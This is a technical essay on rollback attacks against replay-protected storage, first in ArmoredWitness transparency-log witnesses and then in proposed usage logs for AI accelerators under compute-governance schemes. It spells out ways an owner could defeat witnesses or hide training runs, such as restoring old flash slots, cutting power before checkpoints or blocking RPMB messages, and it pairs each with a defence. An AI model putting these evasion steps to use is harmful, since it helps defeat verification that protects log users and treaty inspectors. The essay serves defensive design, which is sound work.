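Witnesses exist to prevent split views, in which a dishonest operator keeps two versions of the log and shows one of them only to a chosen victim. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a checkpoint only after verifying a consistency proof. The proof is a list of hashes that lets the witness confirm that the new log begins with all the entries covered by the last checkpoint it signed. The witness does not check whether the entries themselves are legitimate. Other people monitor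 the log for bad entries, which works only if they see the same log as everyone else.

Suppose a witness has signed a checkpoint for a log of 1,000 entries. The operator adds ten more, and the witness signs the checkpoint for 1,010. The operator has also prepared a second version of the 1,010-entry log, in which entry 1,005 is a package with a back door. If the operator submits that version's checkpoint, the witness refuses to sign because it has already signed a different hash for a log of that length.

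Now an accomplice restores the witness's storage to its state from the day before, so the witness has a record of only the first 1,000 entries. The second version correctly extends those entries, so its consistency proof is valid and the witness signs its checkpoint. The witness has now signed two conflicting checkpoints. The operator can show the second one to a single developer, whose software accepts the package, while the people monitoring the log see only the first.

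The witness cannot discover this later. *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, from transparency.dev, points out that witnesses keep no history of the checkpoints they have signed, which makes misuse of a witness's key hard to detect. Anyone with both checkpoints could prove that something had gone wrong, but the victim may be the only person who receives the second.

### The board and its firmware

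The hardware is a variant of the USB armory, an open-source computer about the size of a USB stick. The variant adds a network port that can also power the board. *Armored Witness*, a 2024 talk by the board's designer, Barisani, lists an NXP i.MX6UL or i.MX6ULL processor, 512 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of working memory and 16 gigabytes of eMMC storage.

When the device starts, code fixed in the processor checks the bootloader's signature. The bootloader encrypts the working memory with a random key, then checks and starts a small operating system. The operating system checks and starts the applet, the program that acts as the witness. The bootloader, operating system and applet have roughly 400, 2,000 and 2,500 lines of code, respectively. They are written in Go with the TamaGo framework, and the device runs no Linux. The trusted operating system drives the eMMC chip directly, so RPMB frames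 do not pass through an untrusted normal world as they do with OP-TEE. An attacker who wants to delay or replace the frames therefore needs physical access to the wires to the chip.

The developers also publish every firmware version in a separate transparency log. According to ArmoredWitness' *Transparency*, the device stores a proof bundle beside its firmware. The bundle contains a checkpoint of the firmware log, a manifest with the firmware's hash and build settings, and a proof that the manifest is in the log. The bootloader checks the operating system's bundle, and the operating system checks the applet's. Anyone can rebuild the firmware from its source code and compare the hashes, so the developers could not easily give one device special firmware without anyone noticing.

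These checks do not stop a rollback, because an old version stays in the log permanently and its proof remains valid. The device therefore uses the RPMB to store the highest version that has successfully started, and the firmware halts if its own version is older.

### What is in the RPMB

The code and documentation place the device's data as follows:

| Data | Location | Protection against an old copy |
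|---|---|---|
| Highest firmware version started | RPMB | Write counter and MAC |
| Up to 256 bytes for the applet's own use | RPMB | Write counter and MAC |
| Firmware and proof bundles | Ordinary flash | Version number in the RPMB |
| Latest checkpoint of each log | Ordinary flash | None |
| Identity counter | Not documented | Depends on the location |
| Witness's signing key | Not stored; the processor recomputes it | Not needed |

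ArmoredWitness' *Storage* (2025) explains how the applet saves its checkpoints. The applet divides part of the eMMC chip into slots and writes each update to a slot as a new record. A record consists of a fixed marker, a revision number, the length of the data, a SHA-256 hash of the data, and the data itself. At start-up, the applet looks for the valid record with the highest revision number.

The hash detects damage from a power cut, as its designers intended. It uses no key, so anyone who can write to the flash can compute a valid hash. It also does not cover the revision number. The documentation calls the design experimental and explicitly excludes an attacker who modifies the stored data from outside. It describes version 0.4.4 of the code, and the latest version of the module no longer contains this package, so these details may be out of date.

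### Rolling back the witness's memory

With checkpoints stored this way, the attack on the 1,010-entry log would work. The attacker copies the slots on Monday and writes them back on Tuesday. The firmware hasn't changed, so the version check in the RPMB passes, and the witness reads a valid record for 1,000 entries.

The attacker may not need Monday's copy, because a slot keeps its older records until newer ones overwrite them. This lets the device fall back to the previous record if a write fails. If the attacker damages the newest record, the device treats it as a failed write and uses the previous one. Erasing the slots would be even worse, because a witness with no record of a log has nothing to compare a new checkpoint with.

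Physical access may be enough to do this without soldering. The project gives custodians, the volunteers who host the devices, a tool for inspecting the firmware. To use it, the custodian flips a switch on the underside of the board and starts a recovery program, which presents the eMMC storage to a PC as a USB drive. Installation uses the same program, so the PC can presumably write to the drive as well as read it. A custodian would still need the log operator's help to benefit from a rollback, since only the operator can sign a second version of the log.

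The applet could close this gap with the 256 bytes it already has in the RPMB. A few full checkpoints would fill that space, but a single 32-byte hash over the latest checkpoints of all the logs would fit. OP-TEE uses the same method to protect files on an ordinary disk. The witness would have to save the new checkpoint, update the hash in the RPMB, and only then release its signature. If the power failed between the first two steps, the newest record would not match the hash, but the previous one would be intact in its slot. The device could safely return to that record because it had not yet released a signature for the newer checkpoint.

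### How the device derives its keys

The operating system computes the RPMB key in two steps. The processor's cryptographic module first derives a 32-byte value *D* from its fixed hardware secret and a constant text. The software then calculates

*K* = PBKDF2(*D*, UID)

PBKDF2 is a standard function that applies a keyed hash, here HMAC-SHA-256, many times, and UID is the processor's unique number. The result is 32 bytes. Nothing in the formula identifies the eMMC chip, so the processor, like the Blackphone, would accept any chip that holds the right key.

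When the device starts, its code checks whether the key has been programmed and passes the result to TamaGo's RPMB package, along with the number of an unused sector for the dummy write that invalidates held-back frames. Barisani's slides do not show how the code makes this check. If it relied only on the eMMC chip's response, an attacker could falsely report that the chip was blank and might capture the key. On the Blackphone, a fuse prevents this attack.

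The factory should turn on secure boot before it programs the RPMB key, as with NXP's i.MX8M. Barisani warns users of an encrypted drive, another USB armory product, that without secure boot the processor derives its keys from a default test key. Others could therefore compute an RPMB key that was programmed before secure boot was on.

### What happens to the witness's identity

The witness's signing key also comes from the hardware secret. In the code that Barisani shows, the applet hashes a text describing the key's purpose and has the processor derive a secret value from the hash. The applet combines that value with the device's unique number and generates a key pair from the result. It never has to store the private key in flash, where somebody could copy it.

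If the flash were erased or replaced, the device would compute the same signing key as before but would have no record of the checkpoints it had already signed. Log users who trusted the key would continue to trust it, although the witness could no longer guarantee that it had signed only one history.

According to the Go package documentation on pkg.go.dev, the identity counter goes up when a recovered device needs a new witness identity. A second key, which never changes, signs a statement containing the device's serial number, the counter and the new public key. Outsiders can then verify that the new identity belongs to the same device and decide whether to trust it.

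The documentation does not specify where the device keeps this counter. It should be in the RPMB, because an attacker who could lower it might bring back the old signing key. Even a protected identity counter helps only if someone knows the memory was lost. A device with a restored copy of Monday's slots appears to work normally, so nobody has a reason to give it a new identity.

### The cost of a protected update

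Speed is not a good reason to leave the checkpoints unprotected. Hartono and colleagues used a USB armory as the model for the counter in CRISP, their rollback protection for cloud software. They report 19.97 milliseconds for a write to its RPMB, which raises the counter, and 3.8 milliseconds for a read. They compared it with three other counters:

| Counter | Write | Read | Limit on increments |
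|---|---|---|---|
| RPMB in eMMC | 19.97 ms | 3.8 ms | 4,294,967,295 |
| TPM | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| Intel SGX, a TEE in some Intel processors | 80 to 250 ms | 60 to 140 ms | 1.05 million |
| ROTE, a counter service run on four servers | 1 to 3 ms | About 15 ms | None |

The figures for the other three counters come from earlier papers. CRISP's own performance tests simulated an RPMB with these delays on the test server instead of using a physical one. With the simulated counter and some tuning, MariaDB reached 83 per cent of its normal speed. This is useful evidence about the effect of a 20-millisecond delay, but not about how a real eMMC chip behaves under months of constant writing.

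CRISP achieves this speed by grouping many disk operations under one counter increment, about 206 on average in one test. It also reports data as saved before incrementing the counter, so for up to 40 milliseconds an attacker could still undo the latest changes. A witness could not take this shortcut, because it cannot withdraw a signature it has sent. For such cases, CRISP has a function that makes the program wait until the counter has been incremented.

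The delay of an RPMB write is acceptable for a witness. If it followed ten logs and signed a new checkpoint for each every minute, it would need ten RPMB writes a minute. These writes, each followed by a read to confirm the result, would take about a quarter of a second in total. At that rate the write counter would last for about 800 years.

### What a group of witnesses adds

A single witness with a reliable memory is enough to show that a log only grows. To make sure they all see the same log, users can require signatures from at least *N* of a known group of *M* witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints then need *N* signatures each, so if 2*N* is greater than *M*, at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must have signed both.

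transparency.dev reported that 15 ArmoredWitness devices were in use with custodians around the world. If a log's users required 8 signatures from these 15, an attacker would have to make only one device sign twice, provided he could also divide the other 14 evenly between the two versions. If they required 12, he would need to roll back nine devices in the hands of different people. The higher threshold has a price, since four devices being offline would be enough to hold up every new checkpoint, compared with eight under the lower one.

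A group of witnesses can therefore tolerate some members whose stored state is wrong or missing, and no storage chip can give a single device that tolerance. Using a group also helps against attacks that get past the RPMB, such as fault injection, because the attacker has to repeat the work on each board.

This advantage shrinks if the witnesses can all fail for the same reason. The 15 devices run the same firmware and store their checkpoints in the same way, so a firmware flaw could affect all of them at once. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network. transparency.dev acknowledges that the network currently depends on a single team's reputation, and wants more independent operators.

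The confidential witness, a prototype of a different kind of witness, runs in Google's cloud on AMD processors that isolate it from the host machine. It keeps its signing key in Google's key management service and its other state in a cloud storage bucket. Access rules are meant to admit only an approved version of the program, and an automated process publishes the rules and access logs so that outsiders can check them. Like the slots on the eMMC chip, its storage isn't replay-protected, but an attacker would have to get past Google's access controls instead of opening a device. If a log user required signatures from both kinds of witness, an attacker would have to do both.

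## Could an RPMB chip keep an AI accelerator's usage log fresh?

The owner of an AI accelerator could benefit from a rollback without anyone's help, whereas the custodian of an ArmoredWitness device would need a dishonest log operator. AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, are processors for training and running AI models. Several proposals for regulating AI depend on a record of what each accelerator has computed. A government might want to check that a company has not secretly trained a model above a certain size, and the parties to a treaty might want the same assurance about each other. The accelerator would store this record in a data centre that belongs to the party under inspection. That party would have unlimited time alone with the hardware, and a motive to restore an older copy of the record if the latest entries showed a forbidden training run.

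An RPMB outside the accelerator could, in principle, be used to detect the old copy. Nobody appears to have published a design that uses one this way, although several proposals call for memory with similar properties.

### What the proposals require of memory

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that accelerators take snapshots at random moments. The firmware would pause the chip, copy the part of its memory that holds the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and compute a hash of the copy. The owner would store the copy, and the hash would be kept for an inspector, who would ask for the copy and for training records that account for it.

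The chip could store the hash in on-chip nonvolatile memory that only the firmware can write. It could also sign the hash, send it to a server that the inspector trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. Local storage suits data centres without outside network connections. But chips made on advanced processes usually have no rewritable nonvolatile memory, so the hash would probably be stored in a separate flash chip, which the owner can copy and restore.

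An owner would have to roll back many accelerators to defeat these inspections. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s. By Shavit's calculation, inspectors who check 771 of them a year have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. To finish such a run in 30 days, the company would need at least 3,800 accelerators. If it restored old memory on nine-tenths of these and nobody could tell, the inspectors would have to check about ten times as many accelerators for the same chance of catching the run. If the restored accelerators showed signs of missing data, each one would be evidence against the company.

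Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, discusses rollback more directly. The paper describes offline licensing, in which an accelerator works only if it has an unused licence. A licence is a file, signed by a regulator, that lets one particular chip run for a set number of clock cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers. The accelerator has to remember which licences it has used. Petrie points out that an owner could reload an earlier state of that memory and reuse a licence, even if the chip had signed its record of used licences.

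One of Petrie's remedies is to record used licences in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. The paper's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles a second. At one fuse per licence, an accelerator with 100 spare fuses would run out of them after 19 months. The other remedy needs no memory. At each start, the accelerator sends the regulator a request containing random data and works only after receiving a signed reply. This solves the problem for licences but not for logs, because the reply lets the accelerator run without showing how it was used before.

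*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, outlines a hardened security module for every data-centre accelerator. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and any required licence were up to date. The report's summary calls for tamper evidence and inspections but does not specify how the module would keep a record of used licences.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), part of a three-part series on these guarantees (flexHEG), goes further and describes a "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator. Both chips sit in an enclosure that wipes their secret keys if anyone tampers with it. A state could use such devices to show, for example, that it has never trained a model above some limit on them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and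 Petrie, 2025) discusses using claims about a chip's past and future behaviour in international agreements. The device needs a complete history to support a claim that something has never happened, because an owner who can remove a month from the log can obtain a false claim.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical part of the series, lists two kinds of memory that the guarantee processor needs. One must hold months of logs, and the other must be secure enough to "detect modifications of partially untrusted non-volatile memory". The list does not specify the type of secure memory, but an RPMB is an obvious candidate.

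An RPMB is too small to hold the log itself. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a detailed log would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator. At that rate, one accelerator's log would take up 26 gigabytes a month and would fill the largest possible eMMC RPMB in 28 minutes. The log has to go in ordinary flash, with only a short summary in the RPMB, much as OP-TEE protects a whole file system with one root hash.

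### A design for anchoring the log

Suppose the guarantee processor, or a similar security processor beside the accelerator, writes the log to ordinary flash. It numbers the entries and links each one to the entry before it with a hash:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ *i* ‖ *e*(*i*))

Here *e*(*i*) is the content of entry *i*, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The latest hash depends on every earlier entry. The processor adds a MAC to each entry, using a key derived from its hardware unique key, so that the owner cannot forge entries.

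At regular checkpoints, the processor stores a short record in the RPMB:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 8 | Number of the latest entry covered |
| Latest hash | 32 | Commits to all entries up to that number |
| Total usage | 16 | Operations performed since manufacture |
| Number of starts | 8 | Rises by one at every power-up |
| Session state | 1 | Open during work, closed after an orderly shutdown |

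The record takes 65 bytes and fits in one 256-byte unit, so a power cut leaves either the whole old record or the whole new one.

The processor also checks the RPMB's write counter. Before each write to the RPMB, it records the counter's current value in the log. When the processor next starts, the counter should equal the last recorded value or be one higher. The Blackphone's TEE did not make this check.

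After every power-up, the processor does the following before it lets the accelerator work:

1. It reads the write counter and then the record from the RPMB, each with a new nonce, and checks the MACs.
2. It finds the log entry with the recorded sequence number, compares the hashes and checks the write counter against the log.
3. If the log continues beyond that entry, it checks the hashes and MACs of the extra entries and keeps them if they are correct.
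4. It raises the number of starts by one, marks the session as open, adds an entry for the start to the log and writes the new record to the RPMB.
5. It reads the record back with another nonce and compares it with what it sent.

If the owner has restored last month's log, the processor detects this in step 2 because the entry it looks for is missing. If the owner has deleted older entries but left the end of the log intact, the processor may not detect the deletion, but a verifier who later recomputes the chain will find the break.

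The write in step 4 also invalidates any write command the owner held back before the restart, which prevents the substitution Western Digital disclosed. If the owner delivers the old command in place of the new one, the comparison in step 5 reveals the swap.

### Which write comes first

Suppose the last checkpoint covered entry 1,000, and the processor now has 60 new entries. It has to write them to the log and update the RPMB, and the power may fail between the two writes.

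If the processor writes the log first, a power cut before it updates the RPMB could leave the log at entry 1,060 and the RPMB at 1,000. At the next start, the processor finds entry 1,000, confirms the hash, checks the 60 extra entries and keeps them, so no data is lost. CRISP cannot start after such a crash, but a hash-chained log can be recovered because the longer log contains the shorter one.

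If the processor updates the RPMB first, the power cut leaves the RPMB at 1,060 and the log at 1,000. The processor would find the same state if the owner had deleted 60 entries. If the processor then stops, an ordinary power failure disables an expensive accelerator. If it continues, the owner can delete entries and claim that the power failed.

| When the power fails | Log first | RPMB first |
|---|---|---|
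| Before both writes | New entries lost, records match | New entries lost, records match |
| Between the writes | Processor keeps the extra entries | Looks the same as a deletion |
| During the RPMB write | The log contains whichever entry the RPMB names | The RPMB may name an entry that the log lacks |
| After both writes | Records match | Records match |

The log should therefore be written first. But the owner can still cut the power just before a checkpoint and delete everything written since the last one. The shortened log then ends where the RPMB record does, so it passes every check. Burke and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who deliberately crashes a system to make it lose recent updates.

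With a checkpoint every minute, the owner could hide up to a minute of work per restart, but the number of starts and the session state would reveal the restarts. A run of 10²⁵ operations on 100,000 accelerators, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, takes about 28 hours. To hide it in one-minute pieces, the owner would have to restart every accelerator about 1,670 times, and each accelerator would record that many starts without an orderly shutdown. Reloading a large model after each restart could also take longer than the minute gained.

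The count of starts would also fix a weakness in Petrie and Aarne's proposed scheme for adding up the computation that went into a model. Each accelerator starts its tally at zero after a power-up and attaches it to any data it sends. The scheme needs no nonvolatile memory for a session in progress, but an owner could leave a whole session out of the reports. A verifier who knew the number of starts could ask about the missing session.

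The processor should update the usage total in the RPMB before the accelerator does the work. Before each minute of work, it can add the largest number of operations the accelerator could perform in that time, then correct the figure at the next checkpoint. A power cut then leaves the total too high, so the owner gains nothing by cutting the power. In Petrie's licensing design, the chip likewise records a licence as used before allowing any work, and the owner loses the unused part when the power goes off. Petrie notes that the chip could keep the remainder only if it had rewritable memory that outsiders could not alter. An RPMB would let it save the remainder at an orderly shutdown.

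### How often to write a checkpoint

Writing continuously at about 50 writes a second would use up the write counter in 2.7 years. A confirming read after each write lowers the limit to about 42 checkpoints a second.

| Time between checkpoints | Counter lasts | Time spent on writes and confirming reads | Log data at risk, at 10 kB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 13.6 years | 24% | 1 kB |
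| 1 second | 136 years | 2.4% | 10 kB |
| 1 minute | About 8,200 years | 0.04% | 600 kB |
| 1 hour | About 490,000 years | Less than 0.001% | 36 MB |

Hartono and colleagues used the 100-millisecond interval in some of their CRISP tests to make the counter last longer. The accelerator can keep computing during a checkpoint, so the delay need not slow it down. The processor has to wait for the checkpoint only before signing a statement that depends on the new entries.

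Shavit's scheme would need far fewer writes. The sampling calculation assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, or about 183 in five years.

The flash may wear out long before the write counter reaches its maximum. Flash memory must erase a whole block of cells before reusing them, and each block survives a limited number of erasures. Suppose, for example, that a block holds 128 updates between erasures and survives 3,000 erasures, for a total of 384,000 updates. A checkpoint every minute makes 2.6 million updates in five years and would wear out about seven such blocks, while a checkpoint every second would wear out about 410. Only the manufacturer knows the real figures and how many blocks the controller spreads the writes across, so a designer should ask for a guaranteed number of RPMB writes.

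A checkpoint every minute seems reasonable. It puts little strain on the chip, and the count of starts makes the gap between checkpoints hard to exploit.

### An owner with access to the hardware

Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's own protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage. In the design above, an attack can end in a silent rollback, a detectable gap in the log, or an accelerator that won't run. A silent rollback, in which an old log appears current, is the most serious because nobody knows to investigate.

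| What the owner does | Result without the safeguard | Safeguard | Result with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the RPMB key during programming | Silent rollback | Program the key before delivery, then burn a fuse so that the processor never sends it again | Owner does not get the key this way |
| Installs a storage chip without the right key | Dead accelerator | None needed | Dead accelerator |
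| Reports a failed storage chip and has it replaced | Silent rollback if the old chip still works | Verifier approves the repair, and the processor changes its key | Detectable gap |
| Blocks messages to the RPMB | Growing number of unprotected entries | Time limit on missing replies | Dead accelerator |
| Delivers an earlier write in place of a new one | Wrong record in the RPMB | Confirming read | Dead accelerator until the records agree |
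| Forges a write on a weak chip | Silent rollback | Write counter in the log | Detectable gap, unless the owner can also reset the counter |
| Destroys the storage chip | Dead accelerator, latest checkpoint lost | Copies of checkpoints elsewhere | Dead accelerator, earlier history still provable |

The verifier has to trust whoever programs the key, which is difficult if a treaty partner makes the accelerators. Petrie and colleagues require that all parties be able to monitor the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors. The same monitoring would have to cover the storage chip. The processor could reduce the risk by deriving the key and programming the chip after assembly, just before the factory closes the enclosure, so that nobody needs to keep a list of keys.

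#### Repairs

Repairs are harder to secure because storage chips also fail without tampering. If one in 200 failed each year, a company with 100,000 accelerators would have 500 genuine failures a year and could hide false ones among them. Refusing all repairs would be expensive, since the failure of a cheap storage chip could then disable an accelerator worth many times as much. But if the processor accepts a new chip without further checks, the owner can discard the latest checkpoint at any time by replacing the chip.

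A safer procedure would require the verifier's signature. The accelerator would send a signed request, and the verifier would take the old chip and read its record if possible. Once the verifier approved the request, the processor would burn a fuse and derive a new RPMB key from its hardware unique key, the new chip's identifier and the number of repair fuses burned so far. The old chip would no longer work if reinstalled, because it would hold the wrong key. A few tens of spare fuses would be enough.

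The new log would begin with an entry that gives the last checkpoint known to the verifier and the reason for the gap. Burke and colleagues' system for cloud software similarly checks legitimate rollbacks against a policy and logs who requested each one and why. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from a set number of parties for firmware updates, and an international agreement could apply the same rule to repairs.

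An enclosure makes repairs harder still, because someone has to open it to replace a part. Petrie and Aarne consider including spare accelerators in a shared enclosure so that it can stay closed after a few failures. A storage chip is much cheaper to duplicate than an accelerator, so a designer could pair two with each processor at the factory and write every checkpoint to both. If one failed, the other would still hold the latest record. If a power cut left them one checkpoint apart, the processor would use the checkpoint with the higher sequence number.

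#### Blocked messages

If the owner blocks the RPMB's messages, the processor receives no valid replies and cannot confirm its checkpoints, so it should stop the accelerator after a time limit. Hartono and colleagues included such a limit in CRISP, where the program exits if the counter takes too long to respond. Without the limit, an attacker could lengthen the period in which recent data is unprotected.

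A short limit is risky in a large training run because thousands of accelerators work together, and one that stops may hold up the rest. A ten-minute limit would give a faulty connection time to recover, but it would leave up to ten minutes of entries at risk.

#### Weak storage chips

The RPMB protocol offers little protection if the storage chip is weak. An owner who extracts the chip's key or forges a write by fault injection could restore an old record to match an old log. The write counter in the log helps, because each forged write raises the chip's counter beyond the value the processor expects from the old log. But it does not help if the chip has undocumented commands that lower the counter, or if the owner uses the extracted key to prepare a substitute chip.

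A tamper-resistant enclosure around both chips would prevent most owners from carrying out these attacks. Petrie and colleagues describe a design that puts all of the accelerator's memory inside the enclosure. If the enclosure works and only the guarantee processor can write to the storage chip, even ordinary flash is safe from rollback. The RPMB is then a second barrier in case someone gets through the enclosure. It matters more with a cheaper enclosure that only shows signs of having been opened, because the owner can reach the chip long before an inspector sees the damage.

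Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. The cost matters because the owner in the earlier example would have to attack about 3,450 boards without leaving visible damage. A method that works on one board in a laboratory may not be practical at that scale.

#### Destruction

An owner who is willing to destroy a storage chip can always do so. This stops the accelerator from working but also erases the latest checkpoint, and some owners might accept losing the accelerator. Copies of earlier checkpoints on a verifier's server would limit the loss to the period since the last copy. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate with inspections as a sign of guilt, and an agreement could treat unexplained destruction the same way. Several thousand broken chips in one month would be hard to explain as accidents, though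 a few may be. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that accelerators send a regular "all OK" signal, so that the verifier can investigate any that stop sending it.

### Where the storage chip could go

Vendors publish little about the memory on data-centre accelerator boards. Petrie quotes NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, which describes a separate security device called the CEC. The CEC checks the firmware in the GPU's ROM before the GPU can start from it, and protects the firmware against rollback. The board must therefore have some secure memory to store the lowest permitted firmware version. The quoted passage doesn't mention an RPMB or replay-protected counters, and Petrie considers it unclear how much secure memory is free for other uses.

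OP-TEE can use an RPMB on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, but that module is a complete small computer, so it is weak evidence that a server accelerator has an RPMB.

A designer has three main places to put the record:

| Location | New part on the accelerator module | What it can hold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated eMMC or UFS chip on the module | Yes | The whole record | New board design, repairs |
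| RPMB in the server's NVMe drive | No | The whole record | Host relays all messages, and drives get replaced |
| Boot flash with replay-protected counters | Only if the present flash lacks them | A counter | No protected space for the hash |

A dedicated chip has the strongest security case because it fits inside the accelerator's enclosure and stays with the accelerator when an operator moves the module to another server. The security processor needs an eMMC or UFS interface, which an existing accelerator may not have, so this option mainly suits new designs.

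Using an NVMe drive's RPMB would avoid changes to the accelerator module, but would protect the log poorly against a hostile owner. The server's operating system would relay every message between the accelerator and the drive, and could stop them at any time. Operators also replace drives and move modules between servers, and each change would break the pairing between accelerator and drive. A drive has at most seven RPMB targets, so a server with eight accelerators could not give each one its own key on a single drive. Many drives may have no RPMB.

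Boot flash with replay-protected counters is attractive because accelerator boards need memory for firmware anyway. The processor would save each checkpoint with the counter's current value and then increment it. The processor would have to confirm each increment with an authenticated read, which AMD's laptop firmware failed to do.

The lack of protected data space in boot flash could also let the owner choose between two versions of the log. If the owner blocks an increment and restarts the accelerator, the processor may produce a second checkpoint with the same count, and both would look current. An RPMB record contains the hash, so it matches only one version. A designer who uses boot flash could reduce the problem by raising the counter at every start, before the accelerator does any work.

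One alternative to replay-protected flash is to burn a fuse at each checkpoint. A burned fuse can't be reset, but 100 spare fuses would allow only one checkpoint every 18 days over five years. A secure element could both store and sign the hash, but it would be an extra part that needs its own pairing with the accelerator. The owner can't tamper with checkpoints kept on the verifier's server, but this approach needs a connection and a rule for accelerators that stop reporting.

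### What an outside verifier needs

An RPMB reply proves nothing to a regulator, because anyone who has the key to check it can also forge it. The accelerator therefore has to add a digital signature.

The verifier sends a random nonce. The security processor reads the RPMB with a nonce of its own and confirms that the record matches the log. It then signs a statement containing the verifier's nonce, the sequence number, the latest hash, the usage total, the number of starts and the firmware version. The verifier checks the signature with the accelerator's public key, then recomputes the hash chain from the log and compares the result with the signed hash.

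The verifier needs a reliable list of public keys. The manufacturer could supply one, but a treaty partner may not trust it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that others can compare the lists. If the owner does not want to reveal the log, the guarantee processor can check it against the agreed rule and sign only the result.

The statement should include the firmware version because old firmware might skip the RPMB check and sign an old log. The signing key needs as much protection as the RPMB key, since an owner who extracts the signing key can sign any statement without checking the RPMB. The signature also can't correct false measurements. Petrie warns that an owner might tamper with the circuits that count an accelerator's work, and even the latest log would then be wrong.

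The RPMB adds less protection the more often the verifier receives a signed checkpoint. A verifier who keeps the latest checkpoint can require the next log to continue from it, and will notice if the owner has rolled the log back to an earlier point. The RPMB is needed only to protect entries made since that checkpoint. If the accelerator reports every hour, those entries cover at most an hour of use, and a company could reasonably decide that an extra chip is not worth the trouble.

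The period is much longer in a data centre with no outgoing connection. Petrie and Aarne consider delivering licences to such sites through a data diode, a one-way link. The accelerators could receive new licences but could not send checkpoints out. Until an inspector arrived, possibly months later, the RPMB would hold the only protected record of where the log should end.
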